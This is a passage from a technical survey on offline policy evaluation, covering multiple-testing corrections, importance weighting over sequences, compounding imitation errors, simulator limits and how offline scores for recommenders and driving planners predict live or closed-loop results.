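A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0025. A test designed to detect a real improvement 80% of the time at the 0.05 level will then detect it only 41% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes about 1.9 times as many cases. That number rises slowly with more tests, to 2.6 times as many cases for 200 tests, but a team with a fixed log can't add cases.

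Small samples make the problem worse. Before any new results come in, *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate computers, works out what its correction would require. If one side won all eight of the pairs that differed, the p-value would be 0.0078. With 12 tests corrected together, Holm's first cut-off is 0.0042, so even eight wins out of eight would be significant only if at least six other tests passed first.

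How many real effects a correction causes researchers to miss depends on which tests they correct together, known as a family. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sensibly proposes that a family is a set of tests from which someone could have picked the best result. By this rule, the tests of 20 candidate support policies form one family, because the company will deploy whichever policy does best. A single hypothesis fixed in advance needs no correction. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) similarly argues that one correction across unrelated questions would cause researchers to miss too many real effects.

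Researchers can also pick a winner by choosing which tests to group into a family. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), one result fails when all the paper's tests form a single family but passes in the narrower family the paper adopts. The paper's reason for the narrower family is reasonable, since the wide one includes robustness checks and a repeated test. But readers can be sure the result didn't influence the choice only if the researchers fixed the family beforehand. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) does this by grouping its tests as specified in its registered analysis.

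In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example of openly declaring families of tests. They trained language models with random rewards and applied Holm's correction within seven families of 10 to 150 tests. They also report a correction over all 290 tests. They acknowledge that they chose these analyses after seeing results, so the correction can't account for earlier choices, which drew on an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs. For one experiment, they specified a separate family of six tests before the formal runs.

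That experiment also shows how misleading the best run can be. In one condition, the best of 16 runs raised a model's accuracy from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The paper's main comparison usually used eight seeds for random rewards and four for correct rewards, which gave random rewards more chances to produce a high maximum.

### What the router intervals certify

Selection can affect the baseline as well as the candidates. Researchers comparing language-model routers often pick the best single model on the same questions they use to measure the gap between that model and a perfect chooser. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (*Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, 2026) developed intervals that remain valid after this choice. They tested eight small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of 200 to 300 questions.

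A baseline chosen this way tends to be too strong, so the measured gap is too small on average. An ordinary interval for the gap can still be wrong, because it treats the winning model as if someone had named it in advance. The new method allows for the possibility that any of the eight is really the best:

1. Calculate an interval for the perfect chooser's accuracy with a 2.5% chance of missing the true value.
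2. Calculate an interval for each of the eight models, dividing another 2.5% equally among them.
3. For the lower limit of the gap, subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the chooser's lower limit. For the upper limit, subtract the highest lower limit of any model from the chooser's upper limit.

The chances of error add up to at most 5%, even though the models answered the same questions. A similar calculation covers the best of 11 policies. All figures are in percentage points.

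| Questions | Measured gap | Ordinary interval | Valid interval | Valid interval for the gain of the best of 11 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 9.7 | 6.6 to 13.6 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 0 to 12.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 28.0 | 23.0 to 33.4 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 0 to 18.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 20.0 | 14.7 to 26.2 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 0 to 20.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.7 | 25.5 to 36.2 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 0 to 17.5 |

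The valid intervals are more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones, but they all exclude zero, so a perfect chooser would beat the best single model on all four kinds of question. The method also shows that none of the 11 policies closes the whole gap.

These intervals don't establish that any router beats the best single model, although Shihab and colleagues conclude that strong routers do. Eight of the 11 policies each use one fixed model, so the best of the 11 can't do worse than the best single model, and a lower limit of zero is the lowest possible. Only three of the 11 are learned routers, and the strongest led by 1.4 to 2.6 points, or three to eight questions per set.

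Gains of 12 points or more remain possible, so the intervals don't show that routers are useless either. They are wide partly because the method ignores that the router and the model were tested on the same questions. A paired test on fresh questions would be more precise. Fixing the baseline first can also narrow the interval. In a pilot with 150 science questions, the valid interval for the gap ran from 0 to 22.5 points. When Shihab and colleagues chose the baseline on half of the questions and measured the gap on the other half, the interval ran from 6.6 to 23.2. The second interval is for a slightly easier comparison, because the chosen model may not be the best one.

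Two other methods query every model and then choose either the most confident answer or the most common one. After Holm's correction, only one of eight comparisons with the best single model was significant, and in that one the method did worse than the single model. On the arithmetic questions, choosing the most confident answer corrected 16 of the single model's mistakes but lost 39 of its right answers (adjusted p = 0.021). On the academic questions, choosing the most common answer corrected 22 mistakes and lost 42 right answers. The correction raised the p-value for this result from about 0.017 to 0.118, so strict correction can hide a harmful policy as well as a useful one.

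### Certified, dominated and unresolved

A company can sort candidate policies into groups rather than name a single winner. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) uses three groups and adjusts its intervals for the number of candidates. A certified policy has a lower limit above zero and passes checks on the amount of data behind it and on harm to subgroups. A dominated policy has an upper limit below the leader's lower limit. The remaining policies are unresolved.

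Their invented example shows why the interval's lower limit matters. One policy has an estimated gain of 1.0, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.1. Another has an estimated gain of 1.2, with an interval of 0 to 2.4, but its true gain is 0.8. Ranking by estimate picks the second policy, while ranking by lower limit picks the first.

They applied the method to 19 rules for setting the minimum price in advertising auctions, replaying 53 million auctions recorded over seven days. The leading rule raised revenue by an estimated 47.7%, with a lower limit of 40.7%. One rule was unresolved and the other 17 were dominated, which means only that the leader was better. Some of the dominated rules still beat the existing prices. Choosing by the estimate or by the lower limit would have given the same winner here, but the method also identified a runner-up worth testing live.

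In this case, going from three candidates to 19 widened the margin from 2.39 to 3.01 standard errors but lowered the leader's certified gain only slightly, from 42.2% to 40.7%. These margins assume a normal distribution, but the standard error comes from only seven daily values. Using a t distribution to account for the small sample would lower the certified gain to about 36%.

A bigger doubt than the number of candidates is that the replay holds advertisers' bids fixed. The leading rule raises the minimum price only when the highest bid is well above the old minimum, so it has to see the bid before setting the price. An exchange could do this, but advertisers who noticed would have a reason to bid less. The 19 rules, unchanged, ranked in nearly the same order on a later season's auctions, where the leader gained 43.9%. But that replay also held bids fixed, so Shekhar and Howard recommend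 testing the rule live rather than using it immediately.

### Winners with a few heavy records

Choosing the policy with the highest score is especially risky with importance weights, because a few lucky records can put a policy first. Suppose the logging policy took each of 20 rare actions with probability 0.01, and each appears ten times in a log of 1,000 records. Each action's true success rate is 10%. If three of an action's ten records are successes, a policy that always takes that action has an estimated success rate of 30%. The chance of three or more successes is 7% for any one action, but the chance that at least one of the 20 actions has that many is 77%. A developer who searches for the highest weighted score will therefore probably find a policy that seems at least three times as good as it is.

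A flexible policy can also raise its score without finding good actions. Suppose a coin toss chose between two actions for each record in a log, and every reward was 1. A policy that has memorised the log always picks the recorded action, so every record has a weight of 2 and the plain estimate is 2, although no policy can earn more than 1. Self-normalised weighting gives the correct value here.

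*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) tested a safeguard based on effective sample size. The procedure rejects an estimate if the effective sample size on validation data is no more than 1% of the number of records. Otherwise, it uses self-normalised weighting on separate test data to check whether the new policy beats the logging policy.

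The procedure was tested on simulated policies whose true values were known. Among 2,000 policies similar to the logging policy, it approved none of the 694 that were no better than the logging policy and missed ten of the 1,306 that were better. The 1% threshold was seldom needed for these policies. For policies far from the logging policy, significance tests alone did not keep the false discovery rate low. With the threshold, the procedure wrongly approved six of 368 policies. Setting the threshold too high made it reject good policies.

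The 1% figure is a rule of thumb, and the simulations were simple. Because it is relative to the size of the log, it requires more than ten effective records in a log of 1,000 and more than 10,000 in a log of a million. The policy that memorised its log would also pass, since its weights are all equal and its effective sample size is 100%, but testing on separate records would expose the problem.

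### Tuning with live runs that a user would not have

Researchers usually develop offline reinforcement learning methods in simulators, where they can train a policy with many settings, run every version and report the best. The published score then benefits from live trials that a hospital or factory with only logged data couldn't run.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, measured what happens without those trials. They first chose settings with live runs, as is usual, and the offline methods still failed to beat simple imitation of the log in half of 306 comparisons. Then, for nine logs from a simulated walking robot, they ranked the trained policies with fitted Q evaluation, which uses the log to predict a policy's long-run reward.

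On a scale where the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1, a policy picked at random would average 0.43. The policy ranked highest by its predicted score averaged 0.09 and scored below the random average on all nine logs. One likely reason is that the prediction errors were largest for policies that behaved unlike the log, so choosing the highest prediction often meant choosing the largest overestimate.

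These 2021 results cover one ranking method on one robot, but they show how much live tuning can raise a published score. Even a user who ran the five top-ranked policies and kept the best would have averaged only 0.33. A paper on an offline method should therefore report the score of the policy that its offline selection would pick, and state how many live runs were used to get any other score.

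## What changes when a decision alters what comes next?

Suppose the company's support policy now handles whole conversations instead of single requests. In one record, the old system asked for an order number and the customer typed it in. The new policy would have offered a refund instead. The next recorded message is an order number, which makes no sense as a reply to a refund offer. The tester can score the new policy's first decision on this record, but the record doesn't show the situation the policy would face at its second decision.

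### How few sequences match

The strictest remedy keeps only the episodes (complete sequences from start to finish) in which the logging policy took every action the new policy would have taken. If the logging policy chooses between two actions at random, an episode of ten steps matches a deterministic new policy with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A log of 100,000 episodes would then have about 98 matches. With 20 steps per episode, it would probably have none.

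Doctors don't choose at random, which makes their decisions more likely to match a learned policy's, but often too few complete patient histories match to evaluate the policy reliably. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their learned policy picks one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Patients had an average of 13 decisions, and the only reward came at the end, for survival. If the policy agreed with the doctors 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 5.5% of 13-step histories would match at every step. At 50% agreement, only two or three patients in the whole dataset would match.

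### Weights that multiply

Importance weighting has the same difficulty in a milder form. The weight of an episode with $H$ steps is the product of the weights of its steps:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

In the random log with two actions, every matching episode of ten steps has a weight of 1,024 and every other episode has a weight of 0. A new policy with some randomness can use all the episodes, but their weights still vary. Suppose that at each step it picks one action 60% of the time and the other 40%, while the logging policy picks each half the time. The step weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average of their squares is 1.04. If the steps are independent, the average square of the product over $H$ steps is $1.04^H$, and the effective sample size is roughly the number of episodes divided by $1.04^H$. For a log of 1,000 episodes, the effective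 sample size is about 680 if each episode has ten steps, but only about 20 if each has 100.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a result showing that, under some assumptions, this exponential growth is unavoidable. In the sepsis study, the true value of any policy had to lie between −100 and 100, but estimates with unnormalised weights varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider.

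Per-step weighting removes some of this noise. A decision can't affect a reward that came before it, so the reward $r_t$ needs only the weights up to step $t$:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(w_{i,1} w_{i,2} \cdots w_{i,t}\big)\, r_{i,t}$$

For a reward at the third step of the random log, one episode in eight now counts instead of one in 1,024. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as in the sepsis data.

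Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that per-step weighting can even make estimates worse. For example, if every episode gains 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second, its total is 0, and weighting the total gives exactly the right answer. Per-step weighting gives the gain and the loss different weights, so they no longer cancel. Normalising the weights at each step lowers the variance but adds some bias, and according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the result is still too noisy for many practical problems.

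The tester can instead weight situations rather than sequences, by estimating how much more often the new policy would reach each situation than the logging policy did. Many sequences of events can lead to a customer waiting for a decision on a refund, and the tester can pool them all. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) explains that this avoids the exponential growth in variance.

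The drawback is that the tester has to estimate those ratios, and the description of a situation has to include everything in the past that affects the future. It is hard to know whether a description is good enough. Gottesman and colleagues summarised each patient by sorting current measurements into 100 groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original policy on only 26% of treatments.

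### Predicting the rest of the episode

A fitted value model predicts the total reward from taking an action and then following the new policy to the end. The tester builds it backwards, starting at the last step, where the model predicts the final reward. One step earlier, it predicts the immediate reward plus the average prediction for the situation that follows.

As with single decisions, the model's errors affect the score directly, and Jiang and Li point out that the data generally can't show how large those errors are. They tend to make untested actions look better than they are. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes research in which such models overestimated the rewards of actions missing from the log, even when an optimal policy had produced the log.

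In the sepsis study, a reward of 100 for survival counted for less the later it came. The doctors' actual mortality of 21% therefore corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality corresponds to about 50. The fitted model valued the learned policy at about 70. By the formula Gottesman and colleagues use, a value of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall from 13 steps to about seven.

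The doubly robust estimate for sequences corrects the model at each step:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{v}(x_t) + w_t\big[r_t + \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{q}(x_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the model's prediction for the logged action, and $\hat{v}$ is its average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. $\hat{V}_{t+1}$ is the same estimate from the next step onwards, so the tester starts at the end of the episode and works back. If the logging probabilities are known, the estimate is again right on average. A good model keeps the term in brackets small, so the weights multiply smaller numbers.

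Jiang and Li show that even with a perfect model, the estimate can have a large variance when chance strongly affects what happens next. The bracketed terms then include random variation that no model could have predicted, and the weights magnify it.

In the sepsis study, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors on a doubly robust estimate with normalised weights. That lead disappeared under normalised per-step weighting, which uses no model. Gottesman and colleagues think the doubly robust estimate was too optimistic because its model was. Its median values for random treatment and for no treatment were also close to those for the other policies, so it was of little use for distinguishing good policies from bad ones.

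### When each step looks right

Scoring each step by its agreement with the log avoids these weights, but a policy can do well on this test and still fail most of its tasks. If each step is valid with probability 0.95, independently, 20 consecutive steps are all valid only 36% of the time. At 0.99, the figure is 82%.

Live agents often do better than this multiplication suggests. Several actions may be valid at a given step, but only the logged one counts as correct. For example, a phone user can often reach the same setting through a menu or a search box. A live agent may also notice that it has opened the wrong screen and go back.

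*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots. One agent matched 64.3% of the recorded steps in a set of phone tasks. On AndroidWorld, where agents act on emulated phones for up to 20 steps, it completed 42.6% of tasks. If each step succeeded independently at the 64.3% rate, the agent would complete only about 1% of ten-step tasks, far below the 42.6% it achieved. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks.

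*GUI-Libra* includes a theorem on when step matching guarantees success. It uses four quantities:

- $M$ is the matching score, the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded action.
- $\bar{\eta}$ is the average probability it gives to valid actions that the log doesn't credit, so $M + \bar{\eta}$ is its chance of a valid action in a recorded situation.
- $C$ is the largest factor by which any situation is more common at some step of the policy's own episodes than it is in the log.
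- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.

The theorem assumes that every recorded action is valid, that a task fails only if the policy takes at least one invalid action, and that the policy never reaches a situation missing from the log. Then

$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \bar{\eta})$$

The proof starts with recorded situations, where the chance of an invalid action is $1 - M - \bar{\eta}$. In the situations the policy itself reaches, that chance is at most $C$ times as high at each step. Adding these chances over $H$ steps gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one invalid action, and therefore on the chance of failure.

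The theorem gives only a lower limit on success, and often a weak one. Even with $C = 1$, if 95% of a policy's actions are valid over 20 steps, the lower limit is $1 - 20 \times 0.05 = 0$, which guarantees nothing. If 99% are valid, the lower limit is 80%.

In practice $C$ can be much larger than 1. The theorem allows a situation to include the history so far, in which case the first step of a task is never the same situation as the tenth. If every task in a log has 20 steps, first steps make up only a twentieth of the records, but they are all the policy meets at step one, so $C$ is at least 20. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless more than 99.75% of actions are valid.

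$\bar{\eta}$ also can't be computed from the log, and a change in it can reverse a ranking. In an example by Yang and colleagues, one policy picks the recorded action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% of the time and an invalid one 10% of the time. A second policy picks the recorded action 40% of the time, another valid action 10% of the time and an invalid one 50% of the time. The second has twice the matching score, but its success rate is 50%, compared with 90% for the first. To catch this, someone has to judge whether the actions that differ from the recorded ones are valid.

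The recorded actions may be wrong too. Yang and colleagues found errors in roughly 20% of the action types and screen positions in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone tasks, and corrected them before testing.

They recommend penalising a policy during training for moving away from one that imitates the demonstrations. This limits both $C$ and $\bar{\eta}$, which should make the matching score a better guide to success. However, it may also keep the policy from finding valid actions better than the demonstrated ones.

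### Errors that compound

An open-loop test can favour the worse policy. Suppose two driving planners each make ten decisions a second. Planner A always steers 1 cm too far to the left. Planner B always aims for the centre of the lane, but misses by 5 cm in a random direction. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back in the centre before every decision, so A seems five times as accurate. In a closed-loop test, A's errors add up. If the lane marking is 85 cm from the car, A crosses it in less than nine seconds, while B stays in its lane.

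A policy's errors can compound. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* explains that a car leaving the expert's path may enter situations that are rare in the training data, where the policy makes further errors.

The primary result on this problem comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. If each step costs at most 1, the policy's total cost $J(\pi)$ over $T$ steps satisfies

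$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. One factor of $T$ appears because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and the other because a first mistake can spoil all the steps that follow.

For example, suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and then gets every later step wrong. It will average about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

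*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the expert could take over after any mistake and recover with an extra cost of at most $u$, the policy's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. This bound grows in proportion to $T$ when $u$ stays small. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and an ordinary log doesn't contain those situations.

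Their training method, DAgger, collects the missing data. It runs the learned policy, has the expert give the action to take in each situation the policy reaches, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. A tester with access to a simulator or a supervised trial can measure $\epsilon$ in a similar way, by asking experts to judge the policy's actions in the situations it reaches.

Later theory shows that the growth depends heavily on the problem:

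| Work | Setting | How the extra cost can grow with length |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) | No further assumptions | Quadratically for any algorithm in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert questions |
| Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | One rule shared by all steps, an expert without randomness, and a suitable training objective | In proportion to length, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed range |
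| *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) | Continuous actions, such as steering angles | Exponentially in the worst case, however long the demonstrations are |

These results can all be true because they rest on different assumptions. Foster and colleagues, for instance, assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. They also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators did not perform worse as the tasks got longer. A tester therefore can't use a general formula to convert an open-loop error into a closed-loop one.

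### What a simulator has to get right

A closed-loop simulator needs to respond wherever the policy's actions would make a difference:

| Part of the world | What should react | A possible false result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Tyres lose grip under hard braking | A policy that brakes late on wet roads looks safe |
| Other drivers | They brake, yield or refuse to yield | A careful policy gets hit from behind by a recorded car |
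| Users | Customers lose patience and leave | A policy that asks ten questions before answering looks thorough |
| Tools | A database records that a refund has gone out | A policy that sends the same refund twice goes unpunished |

Small errors in a simulator matter more when someone uses it to choose or train the policy. Selecting for the highest simulated score favors good decisions, but also decisions whose results the simulator overestimates. Extra training can therefore raise the simulated score while making the policy worse in reality.

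This may help explain the impossible value of 70 in the sepsis study. The study sorted patients into 750 groups, which makes 18,750 combinations of group and treatment, and doctors may have used some of them only once or twice. If 79% of patients survive, there is a 62% chance that two patients given a rare treatment both survive. A model fitted to these records can then predict near-certain survival for that treatment, and a policy that maximises predicted survival will choose it.

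Ji and colleagues also generated patient histories from a model fitted to sepsis records. They describe these histories as the model's predictions of how a patient would progress, so a simulated recovery does not add an observation of a real patient.

Fitting a second simulator to separate records can expose errors due to luck, because the same lucky patients won't appear in both sets, but it won't expose errors that both sets share. In the earlier hospital example, the charts didn't record which patients were robust. A simulator fitted to those charts would predict a 76% recovery rate, the same as importance weighting, although the true rate is 60%.

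Even an error-free simulator can leave the main question unanswered. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) asked whether data from a fixed experiment can show when an adaptive one would do better. They generated six artificial experiments, each with 3,000 participants split evenly between two options. They compared policies using doubly robust estimates, then ran the policies in a simulator 100 times, for 500 steps each time.

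Alves and colleagues' simulator reused the exact reward probabilities that had generated the log, so it was more accurate than any simulator fitted to the log could be. They therefore call their results evidence of "internal consistency" and a best case, not a forecast for settings where the model is wrong or people change. The test can reveal a faulty estimator or a programming error, but it can't show that real people respond as the program assumes. For their three real datasets, they didn't know the true probabilities and ran no such simulation.

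### People who adapt

People may change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The replay of advertising auctions described earlier estimated that a new rule for minimum prices would raise revenue by 47.7%, but it held all bids fixed, and advertisers have good reason to change their bids under a new rule.

Suppose the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid or the minimum price, whichever is higher. An advertiser bids $10, the next bid is $4 and the minimum is $3, so the advertiser pays $4. A new rule raises the minimum to $8 whenever the top bid is far above the old minimum, and replaying the recorded bids under this rule gives $8 in revenue. If the advertiser notices and bids $5 instead, the higher minimum may no longer apply, in which case the price goes back to $4.

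Revenue can fall short of the replay estimate even if nobody changes their bids. An advertiser with a daily budget of $100 can buy 25 slots at $4. If the price doubles, the replay estimate still counts all 25 slots, for $200 in revenue. In reality the budget runs out after 12 slots, and the other 13 go to lower bidders or stay empty.

Shekhar and Howard (2026) distinguish three quantities in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*. Replay value is what a rule would have earned with bids and participation held fixed. Off-policy value is what weighting can estimate when the logging probabilities are known and the log covers the new policy's choices. The live effect includes changes in bids, budgets and competition.

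Five simpler decision procedures, including ones based on replay alone and on a later season's auctions, all picked the same rule as the full procedure and would have launched it immediately. The full procedure recommended a live test first because it required evidence about bidders' responses, which the log didn't contain, not because it had a better revenue estimate.

Shared budgets also complicate the live test. If half of the auctions use the new minimum prices, advertisers may spend money there that they would have spent in the other half, which makes the old prices look worse than they are. Shekhar and Howard recommend a switchback experiment, in which the whole market alternates between the two rules over successive periods. The two rules then don't compete for the same budget at the same moment, although an advertiser who overspends in one period may still have less for the next.

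### Change over time

Users and content also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. News stories expire, companies launch products and customers start asking about different things. A tester can look for the effects of this drift by developing the policy on older records and testing it on newer ones. This won't show how people would respond to the new policy, because the old policy was still making the decisions when the newer records were collected.

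Some drift changes only how common each kind of case is, and the tester can calculate its effect in advance. Policy A is right on 97.5% of the support requests that need an answer and 30% of those that need a human. Policy B is right on 92.5% and 40%. A is more accurate overall when 20% of requests need a human, but B is more accurate once that share passes one-third. At 40%, A is right on 70.5% of all requests and B on 71.5%.

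That calculation assumes each policy's accuracy on each kind of request stays the same. If a new product brings in questions that neither policy has handled before, the company needs new test cases.

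## How well have offline scores predicted live results?

Testers use offline scores to predict how well a policy will perform live, how several policies will rank, or which of two will do better. Suppose policies A and B score 84% and 82% on the recorded support requests, then 74% and 72% with live customers. The offline scores were ten points too high for both policies, but their order and the two-point gap between them were correct. If the live scores had instead been 83% and 84%, each offline score would have been within two points of the live one, but the company would have deployed the worse policy.

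Most studies report a rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks the $n$ policies offline and live, and takes the difference $d_i$ between each policy's two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between offline scores and live results equals 1 if both put the policies in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. It ignores the values themselves. A swap between the two worst policies lowers it as much as a swap between the two best, though only a mistake at the top changes which policy the company deploys.

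Researchers use "live" or "online" for tests on anything from real shoppers to a second simulator. Comparisons with results from real users, like the one at Yahoo, are rare because few researchers can experiment on a busy website.

### Five settings of a recommender at OTTO

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran such a comparison at OTTO, a German online retailer. They trained one recommendation model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They randomly divided OTTO's users into five equal groups and gave each group a different setting for two weeks in 2024. The model made about 26.5 million recommendations.

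The offline test used three measures. Recall@20 is the share of recorded clicks where the model had ranked the clicked product in its top 20. Order density is the share of those top-20 clicks that led to an order. The third measure multiplies the two, which gives the share of all recorded clicks that were on a top-20 product and led to an order.

| Offline measure | Live result | Change in live result per 1% rise offline | 95% interval |
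|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per recommendation | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

All four relationships had the sign that Wilm and Normann expected. Given the last one, a team that used recall to improve orders per click would have lowered them. Units sold still rose when increasing the model's recall reduced its order density somewhat.

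The experiment is less informative about which measure to trust. Across the five settings, recall rises as order density falls, so any measure that changes steadily across them will predict any live result that does the same. The data therefore can't show how a new model that improved both measures at once would perform live.

The 26.5 million recommendations allow precise estimates of the differences between the five groups, but OTTO tested only five settings of one model. Even if five unrelated models had ranked identically offline and live, the two-sided p-value would have been 2/120, or about 0.017.

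For a model with only one goal, Wilm and Normann suggest creating an artificial trade-off by adding a second goal that pushes the model towards treating all products alike. Some of the resulting settings are deliberately bad, so a measure that detects the damage may still not distinguish between two good models. Wilm and Normann also note that offline measures sometimes fail to predict live results, citing, among others, a 2014 study of news recommendations on swissinfo.ch by Garcin and colleagues.

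### A driving score and a driving simulator

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for 15 driving planners, eight of which have complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Bench2Drive runs the planner on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react. The comparison therefore tests whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores in simulation, not on real roads.

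The NAVSIM score combines five parts:

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the planner avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, and TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision. C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations.

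| Planner | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is $1 - 48/504$, or 0.90 (p = 0.002). The order is the same on both benchmarks for 25 of the 28 pairs of planners. In the other three pairs, SafeDrive beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on NAVSIM but loses to both on Bench2Drive, and the top two planners swap places.

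NAVSIM scores are a poor guide to how much two driving policies differ. WoTE and Hydra-NeXt, for example, are 0.3 points apart on NAVSIM and 12 points apart on Bench2Drive.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall in the rankings to its caution. It scores best for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, and they argue that Bench2Drive penalises it for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtake it in the rankings.

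### How far to trust a correlation of 0.90

With eight planners, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the correlation comes from the three weakest planners, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE, which are the bottom three in the same order on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.60, with an exact p-value of 0.35. A newer version of the NAVSIM score, which adds traffic lights and lane keeping, is available for five of the eight planners, and its correlation with the Bench2Drive score is only 0.40.

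A lower correlation among good planners doesn't mean that NAVSIM measures them less accurately. Suppose an offline score differs from the live result by an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, regardless of how good the policy is. Among policies whose live results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation will be $10/\sqrt{10^2+3^2}$, or 0.96. Among policies with a standard deviation of 2 points, it will be 0.55. Adding terrible policies to a study therefore raises the correlation without making the offline score more useful for choosing between good ones.

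One bad policy can even determine the sign of the correlation. Wang and colleagues also examined an older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, for seven planners tested under a stricter version of Bench2Drive. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, though their table gives −0.14. A useful error measure should correlate negatively with the driving score, since larger errors should mean worse driving. But the negative value here depends on TCP, an older planner with by far the largest error and the worst driving score. Without it, the correlation is +0.37, so planners with larger errors tended to drive better, though six planners are too few to establish that either.

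A straight line fitted to the eight planners' scores rises by 3.7 Bench2Drive points per NAVSIM point, and their Bench2Drive scores typically fall 7.5 points above or below it. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, a planner that leads another by one NAVSIM point has about a 64% chance of also leading on Bench2Drive. With a five-point lead, the chance is about 96%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they ignore the uncertainty in the line itself.

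Noise in the closed-loop scores may explain some of the disagreement. The same planner's driving score varies by about 5 points between seeds, and most published scores come from a single run. If 5 points is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7. The three reversals involve gaps of 6, 7 and 9 points, so repeated runs might remove some of them. Repeated runs might also produce new reversals, since Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are only 2 points apart.

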